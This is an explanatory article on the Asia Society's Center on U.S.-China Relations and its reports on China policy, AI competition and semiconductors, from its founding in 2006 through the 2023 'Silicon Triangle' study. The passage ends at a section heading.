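# The Asia Society's Center on U.S.-China Relations and Its Work on AI Competition

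## 2006 to 2017: How the Center was founded and what it does

The Center on U.S.-China Relations ("the Center") is a policy and publishing unit of the Asia Society. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Society, a New York nonprofit, in 1956 to strengthen ties between Asia and the United States. The Center brings together China specialists to advise the American government, publishes the online magazine ChinaFile and holds public events. The writer Orville Schell has directed it since its founding in 2006. He was still director in May 2026, as Schifrin and Vela noted in *U.S.-China diplomatic reset faces unresolved contradictions, expert warns*, a PBS interview about that week's talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

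The Center's mission statement lists policy, culture, business, media, economics, energy and the environment as its subjects, but not artificial intelligence. The Center matters to AI policy because of the people it convenes. Specialist groups under its Task Force on U.S.-China Policy have written advice for Washington on technology competition with China and the supply of advanced chips, and some Task Force members have worked in the agencies that act on such advice. Elizabeth Economy, who helped write the Task Force's first report, later became senior adviser on China to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Asia Society's page *The Task Force on U.S.-China Policy*. The Commerce Department administers American export controls, which limit the sale of goods such as advanced chips abroad.

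The Asia Society has a second China unit with a similar name, the Center for China Analysis, which is part of its think tank, the Asia Society Policy Institute. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia and a China scholar, set up the unit in 2022 while he was president of the Society. Its full-time staff and research fellows study China itself, and the Asia Society lists "Economy and Technology" as one of the unit's five fields. Much of the Society's AI research comes from there. The Center on U.S.-China Relations names only six people on its staff page, one of them a magazine editor. It relies on outside experts for its reports and focuses mainly on what the United States should do about China.

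In January 2026 the Asia Society (2026) announced that Rudd, then Australia's ambassador in Washington, would return on March 31 as its president and chief executive, with a leading role in the Center for China Analysis. The Society named that center three times in the announcement and did not mention the Center on U.S.-China Relations. A press release is limited evidence, but the Center for China Analysis is plainly Rudd's own project.

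### Founding and early work

Arthur Ross, an honorary life trustee of the Asia Society, funded the Center. In its announcement of September 26, 2006, *Orville Schell Named the Arthur Ross Director of New U.S.-China Center* (2006), the Society promised original research, public education, commentary on current events and "critical dialogue" between Chinese and American leaders. Ross wanted the Center to "study and promote this relationship," so its job was to improve relations between the two countries as well as study them. The Arthur Ross Foundation still supports the Center and endows Schell's post.

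Schell came to the job from journalism. In 2006 he was dean of the Graduate School of Journalism at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written fourteen books, nine of them on China. He had studied Far Eastern history at Harvard, been an exchange student in Taiwan in the 1960s, worked for the Ford Foundation in Indonesia and covered the war in Indochina. He also completed everything but the dissertation for a doctorate in Chinese history at Berkeley, according to the biography *Orville Schell* from Cal Performances, the university's concert and theater presenter. He has traveled widely in China since the mid-1970s.

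The Center opened at a time when both American parties broadly agreed on China. From the 1970s to the 2010s, the United States followed a policy of engagement, widening trade, exchange and diplomacy with China in the hope of better relations and gradual change there, though either could happen without the other. Richard Holbrooke, the Asia Society's chairman in 2006, had overseen the opening of full diplomatic relations with Beijing as a State Department official in 1978 and 1979. Schell said on his appointment that he looked forward to joint work on "issues of common concern," and put energy and the environment first.

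As part of that work, the Society gathered experts from science, business and politics in mid-2007 to ask how the United States and China, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, could cooperate. The Asia Society and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change published the resulting report, *Common Challenge, Collaborative Response*, in 2009. Its contributors included scholars from Peking and Tsinghua universities and a research director at the energy institute of China's state planning commission. Steven Chu, a physicist who then ran the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, co-chaired the project until Barack Obama nominated him as Secretary of Energy.

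The plan had three levels. The two presidents would hold a summit soon after Obama's inauguration and announce a partnership. A council of senior environment, energy and finance officials would then set its direction. Under the council, joint task forces of officials and independent experts would choose research topics and run projects. There would be one task force each for cleaner coal, energy efficiency, modern electricity grids and renewable energy, and a fifth for both measuring emissions and financing new technology. In November 2009, the Asia Society and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, followed with a second roadmap, on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and storing it. *A Roadmap for U.S.-China Collaboration on Carbon Capture and Sequestration* proposed starting with plants that already gave off a pure stream of the gas.

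Garrett and Adams, who ran the Center's climate initiative, cited the events of 1971 and 1972 to argue that the United States and China should cooperate despite their rivalry. In those years the two countries put aside two decades of hostility, including a war in Korea, because both feared the Soviet Union. Garrett and Adams argued that climate change was a shared threat of comparable weight, and that decisions by top leaders could again set off much larger changes at lower levels.

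The analogy is imperfect because the Soviet Union was a common enemy, whereas each country's emissions are part of the other's problem, and each is better off if the other does the expensive cutting. Garrett and Adams conceded that China was not yet willing to accept emissions targets. The project's declared goals were more cooperation on climate and a more stable relationship overall. Later events bear out half of their case, since the two governments did work together on climate, but this did not make them trust each other on other issues. By February 2017 the Center's own Task Force counted climate among the successes of cooperation and, in the same announcement, called the relationship as a whole "precarious."

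### ChinaFile

ChinaFile, the Center's best-known publication, grew out of Schell's background in journalism. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *ChinaFile launches in February* (2013), Schell had the idea for an online magazine about China around the middle of 2010. That December he asked Susan Jakes, a former *Time* correspondent in Beijing, to interrupt her doctorate at Yale and edit it. ChinaFile went live on February 5, 2013, with about six full-time staff. International bureaus were shrinking, and two English-language magazines that had covered the region, *Asiaweek* and the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, had closed. Jakes wanted ChinaFile to cover subjects "a little bit further from the news cycle."

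Jakes still edits ChinaFile. The Asia Society's page *Susan Jakes* also lists her as a senior fellow at the Center for China Analysis, so the Society's two China units are less separate in staffing than on the organization chart. ChinaFile sells no advertising and relies on grants and donations. The Arthur Ross Foundation funded its launch.

Its most distinctive format is the ChinaFile Conversation, in which the editors ask several journalists, scholars or former officials a question about a news event and publish the answers together under the contributors' names. In *The U.S. and China Are At the Table* (2014), the editors asked what was likely to happen, and what was at stake, when the American secretaries of state and the treasury visited Beijing for annual talks. *Chips and Soybeans* (September 2025) started from a tentative deal over the video app TikTok and the many disputes it left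 open. Contributors often disagree, as the editors intend, so it would be wrong to quote one contributor's opinion as the Center's view. The same applies to the magazine's later articles on AI.

In October 2023, Schell founded a second magazine, the China Books Review, with David Barboza of the business magazine *The Wire China*. The Center partly funds the new magazine.

### The Task Force

The Center's direct advice to government comes mostly through the Task Force on U.S.-China Policy, which began work in the autumn of 2015. Schell explained its origin to Miller, a student journalist, in *Orville Schell on U.S.-China relations under President Trump*. He said it had become obvious to him that the relationship was "breaking down in some critical ways," and he expected the 2016 presidential election to be a tipping point. He and Susan Shirk, a political scientist at the University of California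 San Diego, picked about twenty people they considered the most experienced in the field.

Shirk was a natural partner because she had been responsible for China policy at the State Department from 1997 to 2000, had held a fellowship at the Asia Society and had contributed to the 2009 climate report. The 21st Century China Center, a research institute that opened at her university, UC San Diego, in 2011, convenes the Task Force jointly with the Center. UC San Diego appointed Margaret Roberts, a scholar of digital politics, as the institute's new director, effective July 2026.

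The other members are former officials, professors and think tank researchers. Winston Lord attended the meetings with Mao Zedong in the 1970s and was later ambassador in Beijing. Charlene Barshefsky negotiated the terms on which China entered the World Trade Organization. All of them join as individuals, so their employers are not responsible for what they sign. The Asia Society lists the Henry Luce Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Janet and Arthur Ross Foundation as the main funders, and says the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands has a smaller role.

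Not every report linked to the Task Force represents all its members. In Task Force reports, of which the Asia Society lists three (2017, 2019 and 2021), the members speak as a group. Members who co-wrote the first endorsed its overall findings and could print individual dissents at the back. Working group reports come from a smaller set of specialists, under the Task Force or with another partner, and do not bind the other members. The Society lists five of these, including both reports on technology, from 2020 and 2023. The advice most relevant to AI has therefore never had the formal backing of the full Task Force.

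The Task Force on U.S.-China Policy's *Memo on U.S. Policy to China* (2025) took a looser form. Shirk and Rick Waters, a fellow at the Asia Society, compiled it from the group's discussions without asking every member to sign. Neither host institution takes a position on the issues in the memo, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the Asia Society.

### The 2017 report to the Trump administration

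The Task Force published its first report, *U.S. Policy Toward China: Recommendations for a New Administration*, on February 7, 2017, less than three weeks after Donald Trump took office. It had fourteen co-authors. The Asia Society, in *Trump Administration Must Reassess U.S. Policy Towards China, Says Task Force* (2017), listed six matters for the first year:

- work with China to halt North Korea's nuclear and missile program
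- reassure American allies in Asia
- press China for equal treatment in trade and investment
- defend a rules-based settlement of maritime disputes
- seek relief from Chinese policies that were hurting American organizations in China
- keep up the joint work on climate change

The co-authors also warned Trump against dropping the One China policy, under which Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Trump had taken a phone call from Taiwan's president after the election. He reaffirmed the policy within two weeks of the report's publication, though there is no evidence that the report influenced him. Schell, a co-chair, told Miller that the White House, the Senate and the Pentagon had been "amazingly receptive," which he attributed to general alarm at Trump's statements.

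The report took a harder tone but kept an old framework. On North Korea, for example, the Task Force wanted to offer Beijing a new high-level channel and recognition of its security interests on the peninsula, and to punish Chinese banks and firms if Beijing still refused to help. News outlets could accurately emphasize either the tone or the framework. The list of press coverage that the 21st Century China Center attached to *How Should the U.S. Approach China?* (2017) includes a *Financial Times* headline about experts backing Trump's tough line on trade and an item from the Chinese state agency Xinhua about experts advising the new government to keep the basic U.S. strategy toward China unchanged.

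Technology was a small part of the report, which covered ten longer-term subjects, from Taiwan to human rights. One was cyber issues, and none was AI or semiconductors. The co-authors wrote that hacking had "opened a new front of antagonistic contention" and that Chinese protectionism was getting worse in high-tech sectors. The report treated technology mostly as a matter of hacking and market access, and hardly yet as a race. The commentator George Koo (2017) liked the restraint of the cyber section, in which the Task Force looked for settings where the two governments could work on common problems. He thought this sensible because criminals benefit when governments only trade accusations.

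James Fanell, a retired naval officer and former intelligence director of the U.S. Pacific Fleet, was much more critical of the report as a whole. The Task Force had concluded that "engaging China from a principled position of strength" had served the United States well and should continue. In *Critical Comments On 'US Policy Toward China'*, Fanell (2017) questioned whether Washington had shown such strength. It had invited the Chinese navy to a major Pacific exercise while China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea. Fanell also thought it had done too little after an international tribunal ruled against China in 2016 in a case brought by the Philippines. More fundamentally, Fanell argued that the Task Force treated the relationship as an end in itself and judged each threat by its effect on relations with Beijing rather than on American security.

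Fanell's examples count against the Task Force's description of the past. They weaken its advice less, because Fanell also thought that dealing with China from a position of strength would succeed, and fully agreed with the passages on hacking and high-tech protectionism. The complaint that members made too little use of their right to dissent is harder to answer. Fanell welcomed Lord's dissenting note on North Korea but found none on maritime disputes or regional security, and suspected that nobody had been willing to voice the opposing view or bold enough to write it down.

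Schell was closer to this critic than the report's wording suggests. He told Miller that same month that the United States had "backpedaled and backpedaled," and that if it continued there would be no relationship worth protecting. But he had not yet broken with engagement, as he later would, and he still held his older hope of change inside China. He said trade agreements could encourage it, since China had made reforms to join the World Trade Organization and might do so again to enter the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among Pacific countries. In an essay for the *Wall Street Journal* that spring, he argued that democratic ideas had surfaced repeatedly in modern Chinese history and would probably outlast Xi's repression. Anders Corr, a political risk analyst, attacked the essay in *Forbes*, and ChinaFile published the correspondence that followed as *Is It Time to Give up on Engagement?*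 (Schell and Corr, 2017).

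## 2018 to 2020: The end of engagement and a first plan for AI competition

### The influence report

Within a year of defending the old hope that China would change, Schell was co-chairing a study of the Chinese government's activities inside the United States. His co-chair was Larry Diamond, a scholar of democracy at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a policy research center. In February 2018, 23 American and 10 foreign scholars, diplomats, journalists and think tank members met in California to plan the work. Hoover and the Center released the result, *Chinese Influence and American Interests*, that November. The working group was separate from the Task Force but grew out of it and shared many of its members. The final version, *China's Influence & American Interests* (Diamond and Schell, 2019), is a revised edition with a foreword that responds to critics.

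The eight chapters cover Congress, state and local governments, the Chinese American community, universities, think tanks, the media, corporations, and technology and research. The working group accepted that every country promotes itself abroad through visits, exchanges and lobbying. It objected to methods that were "covert, coercive or corrupting," a phrase it took from former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull. It also noted that China, unlike Russia, had not tried to interfere in an American national election.

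The findings varied a good deal by sector. The group found that Beijing or businessmen friendly to it had taken over most of the once-independent Chinese-language news outlets in the United States. It was milder about campuses, where it did not generally oppose Confucius Institutes, the language and culture centers that the Chinese government sponsors at foreign universities, but wanted faculty to oversee them as they would any other program.

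The technology chapter is about taking know-how, which the working group itself said went well beyond influence-seeking. It lists AI among the targeted technologies, along with semiconductors and robotics. One of its main examples is the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese program begun in 2008 to recruit leading scientists from overseas. The program's official websites listed more than 300 American government researchers and more than 600 corporate employees who had accepted its money, and many had not told their employers.

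In the chapter's opening pages, the working group ranked informal transfers, through people and partnerships, as a far more serious threat than hacking and spying. But a few pages later it called cyberespionage perhaps the most damaging channel. It also described a joint center for ecosystem research at the University of Tennessee as a Chinese "beachhead," largely because the center's website listed information exchange and technical training among its goals, which most international research centers share.

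The working group's advice was more measured. It wanted recipients of Thousand Talents money to register as foreign agents, and it wanted universities and the government to weigh the risks before admitting students to major research programs. It also asked the Commerce Department to review its rule on "deemed exports." Under this rule, letting a foreigner use restricted technology inside the United States counts as an export, but a laboratory did not need a license just because a foreign graduate student was present. The group thought the best protection was to invest more in American innovation, which became a central idea of the 2020 technology report.

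The approach was called "constructive vigilance," which meant guarding American institutions against improper influence while keeping exchange open. Two of its three principles, transparency and integrity, caused little debate in the group. Transparency meant disclosing foreign money and relationships. Integrity meant that universities and think tanks should agree on codes of conduct so that Beijing could not pressure them one at a time.

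Chinese scholars could use American archives and interview American officials, while China was closing off the same opportunities to Americans, and complaints had achieved little. But shutting American archives in return would sacrifice some of the openness the group wanted to defend. The members settled, not always unanimously, on selective retaliation to win reciprocal access.

### Shirk's dissent and the editors' answer

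Diamond and Schell warned repeatedly against suspicion of Chinese Americans. They wanted investigators to judge concerns about individuals case by case, on evidence, and cited the McCarthy era as a warning. They opposed cutting the number of Chinese graduate students, even in sensitive sciences, and preferred to screen applicants for undisclosed ties to Chinese security agencies, then welcome the overwhelming majority and encourage them to become citizens.

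Susan Shirk, Schell's co-chair on the Task Force, did not think the warnings were enough. In her *Dissenting Opinion*, she accepted the factual research but called the overall assessment of the threat inflated. She wrote that only some of the activities in the report were coercive, covert or corrupt, and that none of them undermined American democratic institutions. In her view, listing them beside ordinary diplomacy made China's activities as a whole look worse than they were. She feared a new Red Scare that would put all ethnic Chinese under suspicion, and thought American overreaction could do more harm than Chinese influence-seeking was doing.

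The China commentator Bill Bishop had a related worry. In Axios' *The growing international influence of China's Communist Party* (2018), he called the report balanced and timely, but objected to the phrase "Chinese influence" because he saw the problem as the Communist Party. The Stanford Daily's *Hoover receives pushback at panel on Chinese influence on U.S. institutions* (2019) reported that a mostly Chinese audience at Stanford was often critical when the authors presented their findings, and that some Chinese Americans were increasingly afraid. But a Southeast Asia specialist who had attended a working group meeting backed the group's conclusions in a response published by APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center. He respected Shirk's view but was less concerned than she was about the risk to ethnic Chinese.

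The revised edition addressed some of this criticism. Its title changed "Chinese" to "China's," and a note explains that "China" in the text means the party and government rather than the Chinese people. In the foreword, Diamond and Schell replied that they worried about how often China's media presence, visits and philanthropy were covert and one-sided, not about their growing scale.

That fairly answers the charge of blurring legitimate and illegitimate activity, but it barely addresses Shirk's main point, which compared two harms. The editors never seriously weighed one against the other, and they acknowledged in the same foreword that, in their view, prosecutors had already overreached in some cases.

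### Smart competition

Less than three months after the dissent appeared, Schell and Shirk led the Task Force to a common strategy. The Asia Society's *Course Correction* (2019), the Task Force's second report, described U.S.-China relations as being at "a dangerous crossroads" and proposed "smart competition," in which the United States would build up its own strengths, work with allies, and cooperate with China where their interests overlapped. In the Asia Society's *How the Trump Administration Should Deal With a Changing China*, Schell said Washington should be "much more forceful" about Chinese abuses and broken agreements.

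Both co-chairs could support the strategy because it combined Schell's demand for firmness with Shirk's concern about overreaction. But it is hard to apply to technology, because the same research partnership can produce a medical result useful to both countries and also teach the Chinese military something. Officials therefore cannot simply sort activities into competition and cooperation.

### Schell's case that engagement had failed

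By the middle of 2020, Schell had given up on engagement, the policy under which the Center had developed. *The Death of Engagement* (Schell, 2020) is in effect an obituary for that policy. It appeared in the online magazine *The Wire China* on June 7, and Schell submitted it to the House Intelligence Committee as a written statement for a hearing on July 1.

Schell did not think engagement had been foolish. When Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, the alternative was a continuing cold war and perhaps open war. Schell credited the policy with keeping the peace for five decades and giving China the conditions in which to grow rich. After the Soviet threat ended, the policy depended on the hope that China would reform. Without reform the two systems could not converge, and if they had no prospect of converging, he saw no reason for Americans to keep making concessions.

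Schell thought the concessions had become lopsided long before Xi. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to see Deng Xiaoping. Deng lectured Scowcroft about American interference, and Scowcroft stayed contrite. In Schell's view, this set the precedent that Washington would be responsible for saving the relationship in a crisis. Bill Clinton later stopped making China's trade privileges conditional on human rights, partly because American companies lobbied against the condition.

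Even so, Schell mostly blamed Beijing for the end of engagement. Hu Jintao, China's leader until 2012, had neglected the growing imbalances, and Xi then refused to make any adjustments. Xi also dropped the language of a "peaceful rise" and militarized islands in the South China Sea after promising Barack Obama that he would not. In Schell's account, Donald Trump's administration recognized that engagement had failed but did not cause the failure.

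Schell conceded that the Communist Party's fear was "not pure paranoia," since Americans hoped engagement would bring political change that might put the Party out of power. He called this an irreconcilable contradiction at the heart of the policy. But if it was there from the start, engagement was likely to fail under any Chinese leader who took the American hope seriously, which makes it harder to treat its end as Xi's "completely unnecessary tragedy." Xi's choices may explain the timing of the failure better than the failure itself.

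In the essay, Schell wrote more about the problems in technology than about policies to address them. He mentioned the theft of American intellectual property and the debate over "decoupling," or separating the two economies, which by then extended to ties between universities. He proposed that each president appoint a senior envoy and a team of specialists from business, government and academia to work out ways to lower tensions. He listed public health, trade, climate change and nuclear proliferation as subjects for continued cooperation, but not technology, and he offered no rule for deciding which scientific or commercial ties to keep.

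One contributor to ChinaFile's *Is There a Future for Values-Based Engagement with China?*, published the following month, disagreed, arguing that engagement was fully compatible with strategic competition unless one believed that unmanaged competition worked to one's own advantage. The contributor argued that the two countries would have to deal with each other, and that turning the rivalry into a contest of systems would make it a fight to the death. In an earlier Chinese reply, *What US needs is a new engagement strategy*, published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Shen (2020) agreed that the old policy could not survive intact but wanted a new form of engagement rather than an end to it.

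Much of this disagreement is about what "engagement" means. Schell declared the end of a policy that promised political change, while the ChinaFile contributor defended managed contact without that promise. Schell's own closing proposal, which he called "minimalist," is close to what the contributor defended.

### A plan for technology competition

The Task Force's main attempt to settle the question of technology was the 21st Century China Center's *Meeting the China Challenge* (2020), a report by a working group of 28 specialists. It came out on November 16, two weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Peter Cowhey, dean of UC San Diego's School of Global Policy and Strategy and a former head of the international bureau at the Federal Communications Commission, chaired the group. UC San Diego organized the project, and the Asia Society's Center had a smaller part in it. Schell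 was a member of the group, and his staff helped publicize the report.

The group met in person three times between September 2019 and March 2020, then moved online and split into four teams, on fundamental research, 5G mobile networks, AI, and biotechnology. Its AI expertise came partly from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose director, Jason Matheny, and director of strategy, Helen Toner, were members of the group. The group was writing for the next president's transition team, whichever party won.

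They concluded that the United States had let the foundations of its technological lead erode, that China was a formidable competitor which sometimes used illegal means, and that Washington was overreacting in ways that could damage American innovation. They thought the United States was still ahead in all four fields. Cowhey also criticized his own profession, writing that foreign policy experts had once had to learn the logic of nuclear deterrence but had not yet learned enough about science and technology to handle China.

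The working group's three goals were to strengthen American innovation, manage specific security risks, and preserve the open global system of research and commerce as much as possible. *Meeting the China Challenge* (2020), the Asia Society's summary of the recommendations, explained why none of these would work alone. Openness depends on better risk management, because an open system without safeguards exposes sensitive work to theft. Risk management needs a strong, well-funded domestic system to protect. Building that system is easier if the country can draw on foreign talent and discoveries.

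The example of Chinese students shows how the goals connect. American universities awarded them 66,690 science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2017, according to the report's figures, as reproduced by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Five years after graduating, 83 percent were still in the United States. A broad ban on Chinese students would keep out some spies and also a large part of the American research workforce.

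The group organized 16 general recommendations, common to all four fields, under the three goals, and each team added detailed advice of its own. The main lines were these:

- **Innovation:** raise federal spending on research and development to at least 1 percent of GDP, roughly its average since 1976, and total national spending to 3 percent. Upgrade American production selectively.
- **Risk management:** fit safeguards to particular technologies and threats. Move highly sensitive research from universities to national laboratories or other bodies better able to vet staff and protect secrets.
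- **Openness:** keep recruiting scientists from all countries, continue joint research in areas such as climate and pandemics, and strengthen American data privacy rules as a first step toward common rules with allies.

Clark (2020), in *New U.S. Strategy Unveiled for a Smart Competition with China*, quoted Shirk's case for starting at home: "Getting our own house in order is entirely in our own hands." This is the most persuasive part of the plan, since more research funding would be useful even if the group had misjudged China. It is harder to settle who should decide which research is sensitive. In ChinaFile's *How Can the U.S. Maintain Global Leadership in Science and Technology?*, a set of essays by working group members, the proposal on university research made the government's visa system mainly responsible for screening foreign graduate students, while universities would enforce disclosure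 of foreign funding and conflicts of interest.

### The AI chapter

The AI team's main conclusion was that people in Washington overrated China's advantage. The United States remained a global leader in AI and had strengths that China lacked and was unlikely to acquire soon. The Internet Governance Project disagreed with parts of the report but welcomed the chapter as a counter to panic.

The team disputed the argument, popular at the time, that China would win in AI because its 1.4 billion people leave digital records that AI systems can learn from. It replied that each further batch of similar data improves a system less than the one before. A working group member writing in ChinaFile added that it was not obvious that China had more or better data than US-based multinational companies. The same member discounted China's lead in AI papers and patents because Chinese researchers had strong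 incentives to publish and patent quickly rather than well.

The team wanted immigration rules that would keep the United States the world's hub for AI researchers. It argued that AI research was global and progressed through open publication, so broad limits on working with Chinese researchers or sharing results with them would slow American progress too. It also argued that existing laws already protected specific applications.

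The team applied similar reasoning to technology controls. It thought measures aimed at particular organizations aiding human rights abuses in China would be more effective than broad restrictions on access to American AI. It also called semiconductors foundational to AI and wanted the United States to invest in advanced chipmaking equipment and build state-of-the-art factories. On standards, it advised working with allies on international norms for the democratic use of AI.

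None of this was opposition to export controls as such. In one of the ChinaFile essays, on military strategy, a member predicted that China would eventually match the United States in basic military technologies and exceed it in some areas. The member wanted new arrangements among allies to protect leads in a few "crown jewels," including semiconductors, modeled roughly on the Cold War committee that coordinated Western controls on exports to Communist countries.

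### How targeted risk management differs from a ban

The report's most fully developed example is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, which the Trump administration had blacklisted. Wu reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Top minds appeal to Joe Biden to reboot US tech policy* that the working group wanted to replace this "total exclusion" with layers of protection modeled on those used in cybersecurity.

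Banning Huawei's base stations from a 5G network keeps Beijing from using them to spy on the country or shut the network down, but it leaves other ways to attack the network. The operator will buy from one of a few other large suppliers, and the network will still connect huge numbers of devices and programs from many countries. An attacker can get in through any of them, a risk the government may overlook if it regards the ban as having solved the problem.

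The targeted approach assumes that some component will fail or turn out to be hostile, whoever made it. Operators would therefore monitor traffic continuously, prepare repair procedures and keep backup capacity, so that one compromised part could not bring down the network. The U.S. government would support open technical standards that let operators combine parts from different companies, which would make a suspect supplier easier to replace and help new American firms enter the market. It would also work with allies to offset the subsidies that made Huawei's equipment cheap.

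The two approaches can overlap. In its 5G essay in ChinaFile, the working group accepted that some countries, including the United States, would ban Huawei's network equipment, and proposed security protocols for those that did not. Some members also worried about how quickly the company could expand from its dominant position. A ban is simple to enforce, while layered protection requires much more of operators and regulators, who have to keep finding weaknesses that a capable adversary is trying to hide. The case for layered protection is weaker where they lack the skill or money for this work.

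### What events have overtaken

The judgment that the United States led in AI has held up, but the gap is smaller than the 2020 chapter implied. García Herrero (2025), in *China's Critical Technology Surge*, concluded that the United States kept its overall lead across AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, while China had made significant progress and reached parity in some important subfields. China's state-led industrial policy had been wasteful but had also mobilized resources effectively. The team now seems to have been too confident that China would not soon acquire America's strengths.

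Its skepticism about data has held up better. The debate has shifted to computing power, where the United States has the advantage. In testimony to a House committee in 2026, the China technology analyst Kyle Chan said that limited access to computing power was holding back Chinese AI labs, especially startups. He noted that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

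U.S. policy has departed from the 2020 team's advice most on restrictions. Washington adopted broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and Chan named export controls, together with limited capital, as a cause of the Chinese shortage. Broad restrictions can therefore hold back Chinese AI, a possibility the team gave little weight. China's gains since then suggest that the restrictions have not been enough to stop it from catching up in some areas. The team was right that chips were foundational, but it focused mainly on the United States making more of them and did not yet see them as the main thing to deny China.

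## 2021 to 2023: The "Silicon Triangle" report on chips and Taiwan

### Chips, AI and Taiwan

The Center's next large technology project dealt only with chips, and its leaders wanted to expand American production and limit China's ability to make them.

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of calculations, and answering users takes further calculations each time. Developers divide this work among specialized chips, using tens of thousands of them to train the most advanced systems. How much AI a country can train and run therefore depends on the speed and number of chips it can make or buy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI computing, this is why export controls on chips became a centerpiece of American AI policy.

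American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips but hire other companies to make them, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, the introduction by Schell, Diamond and Ellis to the project's report, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. The American share of all chip production had fallen from 37 percent in 1999 to 12 percent.

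Part of Taiwan's advantage is that suppliers, service firms and trained workers are close together. The report's last chapter, the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, cites an estimate from TSMC's leaders that an advanced factory costs about 50 percent more to run in the United States. Perhaps half of the difference comes from the lack of such a cluster. But TSMC also depends on foreign suppliers, above all for American design software and for machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

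### The working group and its editors

The Hoover Institution and the Center convened the working group in the autumn of 2021. Larry Diamond and Schell, who had co-edited the influence report, led the group with James Ellis, a retired admiral and former head of U.S. Strategic Command. After 18 months of work, they published *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023) in July 2023.

More than two dozen people took part. The Hoover Institution's *Working Group Participants* lists Matthew Pottinger and H. R. McMaster, who held senior White House security posts in Trump's first term, and Charlene Barshefsky of the Task Force. Participants with chip industry ties included Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer who also advised TSMC as its chief scientist, and Jimmy Goodrich, a vice president of the American chipmakers' trade association.

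Members visited Taiwan in August 2022, shortly after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's trip prompted Beijing to hold live-fire exercises around the island. They met President Tsai Ing-wen and chip industry leaders. They also worked through four scenarios for the next ten years, which differed in whether world trade stayed open and whether China or the United States and its allies led in critical technologies.

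The conclusions are those of the editors, Diamond, Ellis and Schell. Individual members signed the chapters, and the group debated the recommendations at length, but the editors made the final decisions and noted some of the disagreements. Participants did not necessarily endorse everything in the report, and the Center takes no position on it.

The Center's press release got one important point wrong. The Asia Society's *New Report* (2023) says the report called American dependence on Taiwan for chips "a considerable strategic and economic risk," but the report's summary uses those words to describe dependence on China. The editors did worry about losing Taiwan's chips, but they recommended working more closely with Taiwan.

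### American resilience

"Silicon Triangle" argued that the United States could not make all its own chips but should make enough to limit the damage if a Chinese blockade, a conflict in Korea or a natural disaster cut off supplies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for American chipmaking and research. The report proposed judging the law's factory subsidies mainly by how far they would reduce the cost of a sudden disruption. It recommended giving the money to the companies most likely to succeed, including foreign ones, and funding some ordinary chips as well as the most advanced.

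American industry uses too many kinds of chips for the government to stockpile them as it does oil. "Silicon Triangle" suggested instead that the Defense Department buy chips for key weapons years ahead. Companies that build chips into their products would get a 25 percent tax credit on inventories above 45 days' supply.

Most of the advice on factories was about cost, because the subsidies would run out. According to the Hoover Institution's account of the launch, Diamond pointed out that the law's $39 billion in subsidies was $1 billion less than TSMC alone planned to invest in Arizona. Equipment makes up well over half the cost of a new factory, so "Silicon Triangle" recommended letting companies deduct that cost immediately, along with their research spending. It also called for faster environmental reviews, because a federal review took about 18 months and a full impact statement four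 to five years, while the industry's technology changes every two years.

"Silicon Triangle" proposed giving an H-1B work visa to every foreign student who completed a graduate degree in science or engineering at an American university, because training enough Americans would take at least a decade. Like the 2018 and 2020 groups, it wanted the United States to keep admitting Chinese scientists while screening out those with ties to China's military or security agencies.

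The insurance argument does not depend on any assumption about what Beijing will do, since an earthquake could also stop production in Taiwan. But the editors called for a "modest amount" of new capacity without saying how much would be enough, which makes it hard to tell when the subsidies have succeeded.

### Supply chains among friendly countries

"Silicon Triangle" predicted that countries would increasingly trade chips within like-minded groups. It recommended that the United States buy mainly from partners such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and give them better access to its own market. This was partly a bargain, because export controls cost allied companies sales in China, and their governments would accept the controls more easily if those companies had other customers.

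Washington had announced its broad controls on October 7, 2022, halfway through the group's work. Some weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said such controls could be a "new strategic asset," according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. The rules restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. But the Netherlands and Japan, which sell competing machines, had not yet agreed to similar limits and let their companies supply parts to Chinese equipment makers. Chinese firms responded by buying equipment in pieces and trying to assemble it themselves.

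Members agreed that allies should coordinate such controls but disagreed on how. Some wanted a small, discreet group like the committee Western countries used to coordinate export controls during the Cold War. Others wanted a larger body to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1990s agreement on arms and sensitive technology that gives every member, including Russia, a veto. The editors recommended that national security advisers and cabinet officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agree on new controls before anyone announced them.

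### Taiwan's security and economy

On defense, *Silicon Triangle* supported a "porcupine" strategy, in which Taiwan would hold so many small, mobile weapons that an invader would suffer heavy losses. The war in Ukraine had lengthened delays in American deliveries, so the report called for Taiwan's precision manufacturers to build more of the weapons at home.

"Silicon Triangle" also described a weakness in Taiwan's electricity supply. The island kept about 40 days' worth of coal and ten days' worth of natural gas, and TSMC alone used 5 percent of the island's electricity. A blockade could therefore stop chip production without damaging any factories. The editors proposed joint work on energy with the U.S. Department of Energy and its laboratories.

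"Silicon Triangle" included among its economic proposals a free trade agreement with Taiwan and a treaty to prevent double taxation. The United States already had such tax treaties with 37 other jurisdictions. One with Taiwan would be useful immediately, because thousands of workers would be moving between Taiwan and TSMC's new plant in Arizona.

### Limits on China's chip industry

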